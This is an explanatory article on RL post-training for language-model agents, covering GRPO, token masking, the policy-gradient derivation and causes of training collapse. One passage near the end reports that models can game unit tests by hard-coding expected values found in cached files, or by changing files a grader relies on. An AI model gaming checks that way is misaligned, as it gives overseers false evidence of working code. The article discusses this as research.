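# Whether deploying language models as agents raises new problems for reinforcement-learning post-training

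## How language models are post-trained, and what changes when they act as agents

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. A system tries something and receives a number called a reward, and a training program then changes the system to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. Companies that build language models use RL once a model can already write, as part of a stage they call post-training. In the classic recipes, each attempt is one reply to one prompt. Developers now also train language models as agents, which call a tool such as a terminal or a search engine, read the result and continue, sometimes for a very long time. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, dates the field's turn to this kind of training to 2026. Researchers disagree about whether agents need a different kind of training or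 the existing kind with new tasks.

### From pretraining to a scored response

Pretraining teaches a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text from the web, books and code. At each position, the training program adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that came next. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. For example, given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it may supply the name and then continue with other officeholders of that year.

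Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective from pre-training but changes the training text to a set of prompts, each paired with a response that somebody considers good. The only score is the probability the model gives each token of that response, and training updates the model's weights to raise it. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made the classic recipe famous, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this step, with responses written by hired contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

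SFT needs an example of the right answer. Often people can recognize a good answer far more easily than they can write one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits that. It trains two models in turn. For the first, the reward model, the inputs are prompts with several responses each, which people rank; Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine responses at a time. Every ranking yields pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, and for each pair the training program reduces the loss

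−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, r the reward model's score and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response outscores the other. Only the reward model's weights change here.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model receives a prompt, this time without a human answer, and samples a response. The reward model turns the prompt and response into one number, and an algorithm updates the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) and about 31,000 prompts. They also subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the SFT model (the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence). They did this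 because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a language model that optimizes hard against it tends to find odd text that scores well but reads badly. They describe their setup as a "bandit environment", an RL term for a problem that ends after one action, because each episode ends once the model's response to the prompt is scored.

Some prompts have a known answer, a test or a constraint that a program can check, so nobody has to guess at the quality of a response. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) called training on such prompts reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The checker scores the response, and the training program updates the same weights as in RLHF. In their final model with 8 billion parameters, this stage raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%, and on the harder MATH set from 42.0%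 to 43.7%. Adding a reward model's score to the checker's score made the results noisier. Even with an exact checker, the model's average across all benchmarks typically fell as it drifted further from its starting point, while its performance improved on the problems it was trained on.

RLHF and RLVR differ in where the reward comes from. In the lecture *Reinforcement Learning Motivation & Math*, Lambert treats the update algorithms as common to both.

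### Group relative policy optimization

The algorithm that turns up most often in work on agents is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a cheaper relative of PPO. A raw reward is a poor guide to learning, because a mediocre response to an easy prompt can outscore an excellent response to a hard one. The useful quantity is the advantage: how much better a response did than some baseline. PPO gets its baseline from a second neural network, usually about as large as the language model itself, which learns to predict the reward. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

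Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

Suppose a model samples four responses to a math problem, and a checker marks the first and last correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1, +1. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, so the update raises the probability of all the tokens in the first and last responses and lowers the probability of all the tokens in the middle two, even if the second response was sound until its final line.

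If all four responses had been correct, every advantage would be zero and the group would provide no signal about what to reinforce. (The formula would also divide zero by zero, so the version in *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator.) Implementations also differ in how they calculate the standard deviation. Using G − 1 instead of G makes the advantages smaller but doesn't change their signs. For the four rewards above, it gives a standard deviation of about 0.58 and advantages of ±0.87. The online course from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, also uses G − 1 and gets a standard deviation of 0.53 for eight responses with four correct.

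GRPO also inherits a brake from PPO. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability when the response was sampled. For each token the algorithm maximizes

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip holds ρ between the two limits and ε is a small number, typically 0.1 to 0.2. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1, a token stops gaining once it has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling. With an advantage of −1, the push stops once it has become 20% less likely. The full objective averages this over the tokens of each response and then over the group, and subtracts a KL penalty.

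GRPO and RLVR can be used separately, though people now tend to associate them. Shao and colleagues ran GRPO with a learned reward model, sampling 64 responses to each question, and raised their model's accuracy on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. *Tulu 3* combined verifiable rewards with PPO.

### A coding task, step by step

Wolfe's *Agentic RL* defines an agent, at its simplest, as a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Lambert points out in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* that the model's weights can only emit tokens; a separate program has to turn some of those tokens into actions.

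Suppose a model is asked to repair a function in a code repository, `is_leap(year)`, that wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools (for reading files, editing them and running tests) and the task. The model writes a little reasoning and then a call to the file-reading tool, in an agreed format that ends with a marker. The software halts generation at the marker, parses the call, runs it in an isolated copy of the repository and appends the result to the context. The model then resumes generating, conditioned on the file's contents as well as the earlier text.

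One complete attempt might leave the following sequence of tokens:

| Position | Text | Source | Counts in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, and the task of fixing `is_leap(1900)` | outside | no |
| 2 | Brief reasoning and a call to read the file | model | yes |
| 3 | `return year % 4 == 0` | outside | no |
| 4 | Call to edit the line, adding `and year % 100 != 0` | model | yes |
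| 5 | Notice that the file was saved | outside | no |
| 6 | Call to run the tests | model | yes |
| 7 | Three tests passed, one failed: `is_leap(2000)` returned False | outside | no |
| 8 | Call to edit the line again, adding `or year % 400 == 0` | model | yes |
| 9 | Notice that the file was saved | outside | no |
| 10 | Closing message that the function is fixed | model | yes |

The closing message contains no tool call, so the loop ends. A grader runs the test suite one last time and returns a reward of 1 if everything passes and 0 if anything fails. The reward goes to the training program and does not appear in the sequence. *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a training framework for agents, uses the same structure. The agent and environment alternate for some number of turns, and the episode ends with a single outcome reward between 0 and 1.

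The last column of the table reflects a common practice that Lambert calls masking in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The training program multiplies the loss at each token by 1 if the model wrote the token and by 0 if it came from outside. Without the mask, the update would also train the model to predict what file systems and test runners print, which is not the purpose of the training. The model still conditions on the outside tokens when it writes the next call, which is why position 8 makes little sense without position 7.

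GRPO groups several such attempts at the same task. If this one passed and half the others failed, every token at positions 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 gets the same positive advantage, including those in the edit at position 4, which was only half right.

The *policy* is the language model, treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next outputs based on the text so far. At position 4 in the example, the policy might have given the half-right edit a probability of 0.6 and the fully right one 0.1, and training changes these probabilities. The *environment* is everything that responds to the model's outputs. In this example, that means the files, the terminal, the tests and the grader; in other tasks, it might include a website or a simulated user. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is one complete attempt from the prompt to the final reward, so the table shows one rollout without its reward.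 Each rollout in a group needs its own copy of the environment, as Wolfe explains, because otherwise one attempt's edits would appear in another's files.

The *harness* is the software that builds the prompt, runs the calls and ends the loop. On longer tasks it also manages the context, for example by cutting or summarizing old material when space runs out. Lambert observes that the same model can behave very differently in different harnesses, which matters for training as well as use.

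The *horizon* is the length of a task, measured in steps or amount of work. The leap-year repair has a horizon of five model turns. Real tasks have much longer horizons. When the Chinese lab Moonshot trained Kimi K3, a model it released in July 2026, a single rollout could include thousands of tool calls.

In the example, the policy never sees the whole environment. Before position 3, it had not received the file's contents, and it got information about the year 2000 only because a test happened to cover it. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a text adventure game: the agent types a command to go south and receives a message that it is standing in front of a garden, but the full state of the game world stays hidden. The game also responds only to finished commands, not to each token. RL theorists call this kind of process a partially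 observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has states, actions that change the state, and rewards, but the agent receives only partial observations of the state.

### What counts as standard RL post-training

*Standard RL post-training* is reinforcement learning on a pretrained model that gives one response per prompt, which a preference model (RLHF) or a checker (RLVR) then scores. *Agentic RL* is reinforcement learning on rollouts in which the model takes several actions and reads the environment's output between them.

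Both kinds of standard post-training can use the leap-year problem. In chat-based RLHF, a user asks why 1900 was not a leap year, and a reward model scores the explanation. In single-response RLVR, the prompt contains the faulty function, the model writes a corrected version, and a program runs tests on it. An agent has to find the function, edit it in place and decide when to stop, though its reward may come from the same tests as in the RLVR version.

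Whether agents raise new problems depends partly on what they are compared with. Agentic RL on this task looks different from chat-based RLHF in almost every respect. Its reward comes from running code instead of from a learned model of human preferences, and it may not use a KL penalty, since Lambert notes that developers often weaken or drop the penalty when the reward is an exact check. But single-response RLVR had already made those changes without agents. Agentic RL differs from single-response RLVR in the middle of the rollout, where outside text enters the sequence and the model's actions change things, such as files, that its later actions must take into account.

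Sources differ on what they compare agentic RL with. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, groups reward models and rule-based checkers together under the older approach. It describes that approach as a decision process with a horizon of T = 1, where the episode ends after one response, and agentic RL as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with T greater than 1. Lambert compares agentic RL with RLHF specifically, and finds that multi-step tool use resembles classic reinforcement learning (the kind that trains controllers and game players) more closely than the RLHF loop.

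Setting T = 1 is partly a choice of convention, because it counts a whole response as one action. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) and Wolfe instead model single-response training token by token, so an ordinary math solution already takes hundreds or thousands of steps, with one reward at the end. By that count, agents differ less in the number of steps than in what a step can do. Appending a token to a text has exactly one possible result, while running a command can have many, some of which depend on facts outside the model's context.

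Some cases are borderline. Wolfe describes ToRL, which trains models on competition math and lets them run code partway through a solution, only once per problem in most of the experiments. This is agentic RL by the definition above, because the model reads the code interpreter's result before continuing. Everything else in the method, including the answer checking and the GRPO updates, could also be used in single-response RLVR.

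## The argument that only the environment changes

An agent's rollout mixes text that the model wrote with text from outside, such as a file system's responses to commands or a user's next message. The training program does not need to predict the outside text, because the formula for updating the weights contains only the reward and the probabilities of the model's own tokens. The formula has the same form for one turn or a thousand. People who think that agents need no new kind of training rely on this result to argue that a developer who can train a model on math problems can train an agent by replacing the math problems with an environment.

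### Why the environment's terms drop out

Let θ stand for the model's weights and τ for a rollout. At turn t, the model reads the context so far, h_t, and writes an output, a_t. The environment replies with o_{t+1}. The probability of the whole rollout is a product in which the two sides alternate:

p_θ(τ) = d(o₀) · π_θ(a₀ | h₀) · P(o₁ | h₀, a₀) · π_θ(a₁ | h₁) · P(o₂ | h₁, a₁) · … · π_θ(a_T | h_T)

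Here d is the probability of drawing this task from the training set, π_θ is the policy and P gives the probabilities of the environment's replies. For the leap-year repair, the product has one factor for the task, five for the model's turns and four for the replies between them.

Training tries to raise J(θ), the average reward R(τ) over all the rollouts that the policy might produce. To do so, the program needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which to move the weights so that J rises fastest. Nobody can list every possible rollout, but a rule from calculus (∇p = p · ∇log p) turns the gradient into an average over rollouts, which a program can estimate by sampling:

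∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · ∇log p_θ(τ) ]

The logarithm turns the long product into a sum:

log p_θ(τ) = log d(o₀) + Σ log π_θ(a_t | h_t) + Σ log P(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)

Changing the weights does not change which tasks are in the training set, or what a file system prints in reply to a given command. The first and last terms therefore have a gradient of zero, and what remains is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t | h_t) ]

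None of this is specific to language models. OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization*, a tutorial on RL in general, derives the same formula, and Lambert repeats the derivation in his textbook on RLHF. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explicitly states the premise for agents, which is that the task distribution and the environment's behavior do not depend on θ.

Each π_θ(a_t | h_t) is a product over tokens, so the last sum runs over every token the model wrote. In the leap-year rollout, those are the tokens at positions 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which are also the ones the mask keeps. The mask therefore follows from the algebra. As *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) puts it, outside tokens "enter the context but receive no probability". *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes the corresponding code, which runs the complete rollout through the model once,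 reads off each token's log-probability, sums the values at positions the model wrote and multiplies the sum by the advantage. Without the mask, the gradient would spike whenever the environment printed something unexpected.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) splits the gradient into a pull toward successful rollouts and a push away from failed ones, and shows that the split holds for any number of turns T. A single response is the case T = 1. The multi-turn version adds one quantity, the probability that a rollout reaches turn t. If an agent has a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, only about 39% of its rollouts reach the tenth, so training produces less data about late turns than about early ones.

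Although the environment's probabilities vanish from the formula, they still affect the answer, because they help to determine which rollouts the program samples. Suppose that an agent repairing the leap-year function writes the half-right edit with probability 0.6 and the fully right one with probability 0.4. It then runs a test suite that picks years at random and includes 2000 half the time. If 2000 comes up, the agent sees its mistake and fixes it with probability q, currently 0.5. If not, it stops with the mistake in place. The final grader always checks 2000. The average reward is

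J = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × q

so a small increase in q raises the reward by 0.3 times as much. (For simplicity, treat q as if it were one of the weights.) The 0.3 depends on the test suite, but the training program can find it without any information about the suite. In 15% of rollouts the agent makes the half-right edit, sees the failure and fixes it. Those rollouts earn a reward of 1, and the gradient of log q is 1/q = 2, so their contribution to the average is 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. Failed fixes earn 0 and contribute nothing. If the suite never included 2000, the formula would be the same, but its value for q would be zero, and the agent would learn nothing about fixing this mistake.

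Stanford's course notes *Policy Gradients* make the general point that changing the policy parameters θ changes which states the policy visits, but computing the gradient does not require a derivative of that effect.

The premise fails if a copy of the model with the current weights plays the simulated user, because the replies then depend on θ. In that case the developer has to freeze the copy or count its text among the model's own actions. The premise still holds for terminals, websites and test runners.

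### Lambert, Brown and Douglas

Lambert states the conclusion on a slide in his mid-2026 lecture on tool use, under the heading "Same post-training applies". According to the slide, SFT on recorded tool use teaches a model the format of calls and which tool to pick, preference tuning still works but has become less popular, and RL with feedback from an environment gets most of the attention at the leading labs. His best example is Moonshot's report on Kimi K3. It has about seven pages on environments and the isolated machines that run them, but only one sentence on the RL algorithm, in which Moonshot says it follows the one for the earlier Kimi K2.5. This is good evidence that most of the work now goes into environments, but weaker evidence that nothing in the algorithm had to change, since K2.5 could already have departed from the recipes used for math.

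Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which builds tools for RL and rents out computing power, argues in *Training Agentic Reasoners* (2025) that reasoning models and agents are "kind of the same thing". A developer who builds an agent already has a harness, a set of tasks and some way of evaluating the results. Brown matches these with the parts of an RL problem. The harness is the environment, evaluations are the rewards, prompts are the tasks and a call to a language model is the policy. He describes the usual routine of adjusting a prompt, checking the scores and adjusting again as doing RL by hand.

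Brown's open-source library, Verifiers, implements this mapping. Its rollout function sets up a starting state and then loops through turns until the task is over, much as an ordinary agent program does. A developer can use the same environment to evaluate a model, collect examples for SFT and run RL. Brown demonstrated the library on Wordle, a word-guessing game, with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT. He said that it worked reasonably well but gave no success rate. The demonstration tests the mapping, but Wordle is too short to show whether long tasks train well.

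Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling up RL at Anthropic, told Patel in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (May 2025) that RL on language models had finally worked. He said it could bring a model to expert human performance "given the right feedback loop", meaning a reward that reliably tracks correctness, such as a check against a known answer or a set of unit tests. He said that only competitive programming and math had shown this conclusively so far, and that nobody had yet demonstrated agents that perform well over long tasks, though he expected someone would. When asked why computer use (operating ordinary software through its screen) should be close when existing demonstrations were poor, he answered that it does not differ fundamentally from software engineering. He said its inputs can all be represented as tokens, and the only difference he saw was that it is slightly harder to turn into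 a feedback loop.

Later results fit his expectation. According to Lambert, as RL compute increased, Kimi K3's scores rose in eight agentic domains, and so did its average number of steps. Training produced the longer tool use without anyone prompting for it.

In the same lecture, Lambert calls agentic RL in mid-2026 "qualitatively different" from the math RL of 2025, which seems to point the other way. But his reasons are about cost. Each point of improvement on a benchmark takes far more computation, and few labs can afford to train comparison models from scratch. His example is TMax, an open recipe for training agents that work in a terminal. He reports that one standard run of its 9-billion-parameter model occupied eight servers of high-end Nvidia chips for two to three days, with six of the servers used only to generate rollouts. The isolated machines for the agent's commands cost about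 $3,150 more. Yet TMax rewards only the outcome of a rollout and uses a variant of GRPO.

Both statements can be true, because one is about the kind of update and the other is about what running it requires. The cost also slows learning about agent training, even if the equations are old. A researcher who could train a small model on math twenty times could change one part of the setup at a time and see the effect, but a lab that can afford only one large agent run has to guess which parts mattered.

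### One step against many

The survey by Zhang and colleagues makes the best-developed case that agentic RL is different in kind. It calls agentic RL a "paradigm shift" and supports this by formally contrasting a one-step process with a partially observable process that has many steps. Treating each token of a single response as a step falls between the two, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) described this view before agentic RL became common. In the table below, the outer columns follow the survey and the middle column follows the 2023 paper.

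| | One-step process | Single response, counted in tokens | Partially observable, many-step process |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt | the text so far | the whole world at step t, of which the model receives only an observation |
| Action | a complete response | one token | free text, or a marked-off action such as a search or an edit |
| After an action | the episode ends | the token joins the text, with certainty | a new state, drawn from probabilities that depend on the old state and the action |
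| Reward | one score | one score at the end | a score for finishing the task, possibly with smaller ones for progress |
| Goal | highest average score | highest average score | highest average of Σ γᵗ · R_t, with γ between 0 and 1 |

The middle column also has many steps, so the number of steps cannot be what separates agents from chatbots. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) argues that it is more appropriate to treat the whole response as one action than to count each token as a step, because a completed response has no effect on which prompt comes next. The choice does not change the update when all the tokens share one advantage. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so multiplying that sum by the advantage gives the same result as multiplying each token's log-probability by the advantage and then adding.

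The survey also divides actions too sharply. It says that free text leaves the environment unchanged and that only marked-off actions, such as tool calls, can query or alter it. But a message to a simulated customer is free text, and it changes what the customer writes next.

The last two rows of the table describe one option among several. Many agent-training setups use neither rewards for progress nor the discount factor γ, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* assigns the reward to the final token of the rollout and zero to every earlier token, and *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* gives a single reward of 0 or 1 after tests have checked the state of the environment. With a reward like that, the goal reduces to the average score, as in the other two columns. Discounting would also be awkward on very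 long tasks, because with γ = 0.99 a reward at the thousandth step would be multiplied by about 0.00004. Lambert nevertheless thinks discounting may become relevant again for agents, because tool calls are separate decisions with different long-term consequences, whereas the tokens of a chat response are judged as a whole.

The survey is right that the remaining rows, for the state and for what follows an action, show a real difference. Adding a token to a text has one possible result, whereas an agent's command can return a reply that the model could not have predicted.

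This affects algorithms such as PPO that estimate the value of a state, meaning the reward expected from that point on. Lambert notes that in a single response, the value of choosing a token is any immediate reward plus the (discounted) value of the text with that token added. For an agent, the value of running a command is an average over all the outputs the command might produce, and any one rollout contains only one of them. GRPO has no value network, but the same randomness affects its rewards. Two agents that make the same half-right edit and run the same random test suite can get different scores because the tests included the year 2000 for only one of them.

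Partial observation matters less for the derivation. The policy's terms depend only on the text the model read, and anything hidden from the model affects only the environment's terms, which drop out. Stanford's (2026) lecture slides on policy gradients accordingly let the policy depend on either states or observations. Models that aren't agents also face hidden information. For example, a model that writes a single response to a coding problem usually cannot see the tests that will grade it. An agent may be able to run some of those tests and learn from the results, so gathering information becomes part of the behavior that training has to reward.

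The survey distinguishes two kinds of training, but its section on algorithms presents REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient method), PPO, GRPO and DPO (which learns directly from preference pairs) as components of both. Its formula for REINFORCE makes the response depend only on the initial state, with no place for a reply from the environment. A later review, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also describes a paradigm shift, from independent responses to whole trajectories, but gives the standard formulas for PPO and GRPO with one prompt and one response. These omissions do not prove that the old formulas suffice, but they suggest that the shift, as both papers describe it, concerns the problem more than the update rule.

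### Three senses of "new challenge"

Much of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing three claims: that agents require a new objective, that they require a new algorithm, and that they require new data and engineering. The evidence differs for each.

Agentic RL maximizes average reward over interactions with an environment, whereas RLHF averages over isolated responses. This objective is new relative to RLHF but not to RL in general, since the one that the survey gives for agentic RL is the one that RL textbooks start from. In his textbook, Lambert lists what RLHF removed from the standard setup, including state transitions, rewards at individual steps and usually any horizon longer than one. Agents bring back the transitions and the long horizon, and sometimes the step rewards. Lambert's introductory example of ordinary RL is a thermostat that switches a heater on or off, reads the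 new temperature and decides again. An agent that edits a file, reads the test results and edits again has the same structure.

A new algorithm would mean a different rule for turning rollouts into changes to the model's weights. Developers have kept the core formula but modified what surrounds it. Lambert writes that since GRPO became popular, much of the innovation in RL algorithms has gone into keeping training stable when the sampling software and the training software assign different probabilities to the same tokens, particularly for large models with long agentic rollouts. The resulting methods mostly change how much weight each token's term receives in the formula. Some cap that weight, and others discard the token if the two probabilities differ too much. A skeptic can call these methods repairs to an old algorithm, but the distinction matters little to someone whose training run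 collapses without them.

Almost everyone sees a large change in the data and engineering required. Lambert observes that for RL on math, developers needed prompts and a way to check answers. For agents, they need working file systems, services and tests, in isolated containers and in large numbers. TMax alone has about 14,600 generated terminal environments, with tasks that range from single commands to workflows of 30 to 60 steps. These environments can break in ways that a list of math problems cannot. Keys for outside services expire, a machine runs out of processing capacity, or a data file mentioned in the task description is missing. If the file is missing, the agent may fail through no fault of its own, and the update will still lower the probabilities of the actions it took.

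Brown and Douglas make claims about the objective and the core algorithm, and the derivation supports those claims. The survey's strongest point is about the structure of the problem. Lambert's two statements are consistent if "same" refers to the update and "different" refers to the cost and the engineering. None of these claims implies that agents will be easy to train.

### What the derivation leaves open

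The formula gives the right direction when averaged over infinitely many rollouts, but a real program has only a handful for each task. In the leap-year example, 15% of rollouts contain a successful fix after a failed test, so more than a quarter of all groups of eight will contain no such fix to reinforce. OpenAI says a key problem with these methods is the number of rollouts needed for a steady estimate, and it describes two remedies. One subtracts a baseline from the reward, which reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. The other credits each action only with rewards that arrive after it, which does nothing when the only reward comes at the end, after every action. The noise also tends to grow with the length of the rollout, which makes credit assignment a larger problem for agents.

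According to the conference's written version of Brown's talk, when GRPO scores only outcomes, comparing rollouts does not by itself identify the token that led a rollout to succeed or fail. Brown's own account of this step is too optimistic, because he describes RL as finding that token.

The derivation also assumes that the rollouts come from exactly the policy that the program is about to update. OpenAI warns that after one update on a batch, the quantity the program minimizes is no longer connected to performance and can keep falling while the policy gets worse. PPO and GRPO limit the damage with the clipping described earlier. But Lambert points out that practice departs from the theory even before the first update, because the program that generates text and the program that trains on it can assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. Slow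 rollouts add to the problem. One attempt may take much longer than the rest because it makes more tool calls, and the hardware sits idle until it finishes. To avoid this delay, developers run sampling and training at the same time, so some of the data comes from an older version of the policy.

The reward R(τ) is a number in the equations, which work equally well if it measures the wrong thing. Douglas, whose case depends on clean feedback, told Patel that even unit tests can be gamed, since a model that finds the tests in cached files may hard-code the expected values. Brown concludes that an evaluation should make doing the task easier than gaming it. That is harder to arrange for an agent than for a model that submits one answer, because the agent can read and change the files around the task, sometimes including files the grader relies on.

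Finally, training maximizes an average over the training tasks and the training environment. The terms d and P drop out of the gradient, but they still determine what the policy learns to do well. An agent that has learned to fix its edit whenever the year 2000 appears in a test gains nothing from that skill in a repository whose tests never include that year. Brown suspects that Claude works well as a coding agent because Anthropic trained it in almost the same kind of loop. When Patel asked whether a model would be able to do someone's taxes by the end of 2026, Douglas said it depended on whether anyone cared enough to do some RL on interpreting the tax code. On this account, the method stays the same for every kind of work, but someone still has to build a good environment for each, unless what a model learns in one carries over to the others.

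## Multi-step tool use and the stability of training

Training runs for agents often improve for a few hundred updates and then collapse. The reward falls, the model's text becomes repetitive or broken, and further training does not repair it. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes sudden collapses in both reasoning tasks and multi-turn tool use, so the problem is not limited to agents. Tool use could still make collapse more likely, because it adds text to the rollout that the model did not write.

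### What the mask leaves in

Developers new to multi-turn training sometimes forget to mask tool output, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL post-training, lists among the standard mistakes. Even with the mask, tool output still affects the update, because the model conditions on it when writing everything that follows.

Problems arise when a tool's reply looks unlike anything the model would write, such as a long error trace or a truncated dump of numbers. Prompts in single-response tasks can also contain strange text, but the developer chose those prompts in advance and can inspect them. An agent's mistakes help determine what it reads next. A malformed command produces an error message, and a model that handles the message badly may write another malformed command.

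### From unusual tool output to unstable updates

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, studied this loop in models that solve competition math by writing Python code, running it and reading the results. They started from base models in Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, without any SFT. In one rollout they examined token by token, the interpreter's output contained tokens that the model considered extremely unlikely. The model's own first turn consisted of high-probability tokens, but its second and third turns contained stretches of unlikely ones, and its fourth was nonsense. They argue that an unfamiliar context makes the model less certain what comes next, so sampling picks unlikely tokens more often, and those tokens become part of the context for the next turn.

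Unlikely tokens also produce large updates. Xue and colleagues calculated the size of the gradient at a single token, with respect to the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). Apart from an averaging factor and the on-off effect of clipping, it is

ρ · |A| · √( 1 − 2P(c) + Σ P(j)² )

where A and ρ are the advantage and the probability ratio from GRPO's formula, c is the sampled token, P gives the model's current probabilities and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001. The square root is about 0.0014 if the model samples the likely token and 1.41 if it samples the unlikely one, a thousand times as much.

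The square root is at most √2, so it cannot make the gradient explode by itself, but ρ can. Xue and colleagues sampled data in batches of 512 and updated on 128 at a time, so the weights had changed three times before the last quarter of each batch was used. If a token had a probability of 0.0001 at sampling and now has 0.002, ρ is 20. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −1, GRPO's clipping rule takes the smaller of 20 × −1 and 1.2 × −1, which is −20. Clipping therefore does not limit how strongly the update pushes down a token that has become more likely, so a few rare tokens can dominate the update.

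The remedy in SimpleTIR is a filter on whole rollouts. If any turn contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, which Xue and colleagues call a void turn, the program leaves the rollout out of the update. They compared this with other remedies on a model with 7 billion parameters, using the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and a set of 500 problems from MATH:

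| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop rollouts with a void turn | 50.5% | 88.4% |
| Ordinary multi-turn training | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Mask the tokens with the lowest probabilities | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Mask the tokens with the highest ratios ρ | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the rollout | 26.1% | 77.3% |

Ordinary multi-turn training did slightly worse on AIME than a text-only baseline, which scored 22.1%.

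These results are stronger evidence for the filter than for the explanation. If rare tokens and large ratios were the whole problem, masking them should have solved most of it, but it barely helped. Xue and colleagues respond that the thresholds are hard to tune, and that such masks still let a late breakdown count against sound work in earlier turns. Much of the filter's benefit may therefore come from not penalizing a whole rollout for a failure near its end.

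Other papers explain the collapse differently. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) points out that PPO stays comparatively stable on search tasks where GRPO collapses, which a theory based on rare tokens alone does not predict. It attributes the collapse to a spiral in which the likelihoods of both correct and incorrect responses stagnate or fall. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) attributes it to the special tokens that mark where a tool call begins and where a message ends. In its experiments, RL reinforced these tokens so strongly that the model eventually opened a tool call and immediately ended the message.

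That last failure depends on a tool-call format, so single-response math training cannot produce it in the same form. SFT on examples of tool use before RL can partly prevent it. This made training smooth for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, although another with 1.7 billion still collapsed occasionally. Xue and colleagues avoided SFT because they wanted the model to discover its own ways of reasoning, but they acknowledge that SFT improves scores. ReTool, which uses SFT first, reached 67.0% on AIME 2024 with 32 billion parameters, compared with 59.9% for SimpleTIR at the same size, though ReTool started from a model already specialized in math.

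### Collapse in games and longer interactions

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained small models in four environments. In Bandit, the model makes one choice between two options with random payoffs. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle where some moves cannot be undone, Frozen Lake is a grid on which the player sometimes slips, and WebShop is a simulated online store. For the first three, *RAGEN* used a model with half a billion parameters, sampled 16 rollouts from each of eight starting points and allowed up to five turns.

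Models trained with PPO and GRPO improved early in Bandit and Sokoban and then collapsed. Their reasoning had varied between rollouts but turned into a fixed template, a pattern Wang and colleagues call the Echo Trap. A drop in the spread of rewards among rollouts from the same starting point was an early warning of collapse. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Runs rarely recovered once gradient spikes appeared.

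Their main remedy was to train only on the starting points with the most varied rewards. Dropping the least varied quarter kept PPO stable on Frozen Lake for about 140 steps instead of 100, and dropping half prevented the collapse. They also removed the KL penalty and raised the upper clipping limit, two changes they took from a recipe for single-response training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* likewise reports that a higher clipping limit helps agents.

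Wang and colleagues conclude that multi-turn RL introduces new instabilities, but their Bandit results weaken that conclusion. Bandit has only one turn, and training on it collapsed too. The model's written reasoning also shrank by almost the same proportion in both settings over 200 steps, from 66 to 18 tokens in Bandit and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban. In WebShop, the most realistic of the four environments, both algorithms worked without the extra remedies. These experiments show how a small model can get stuck when it trains repeatedly on a narrow task, whether the task has one turn or several. A successor, *RAGEN-2* (2026), focuses on the collapse of reasoning in agentic RL.

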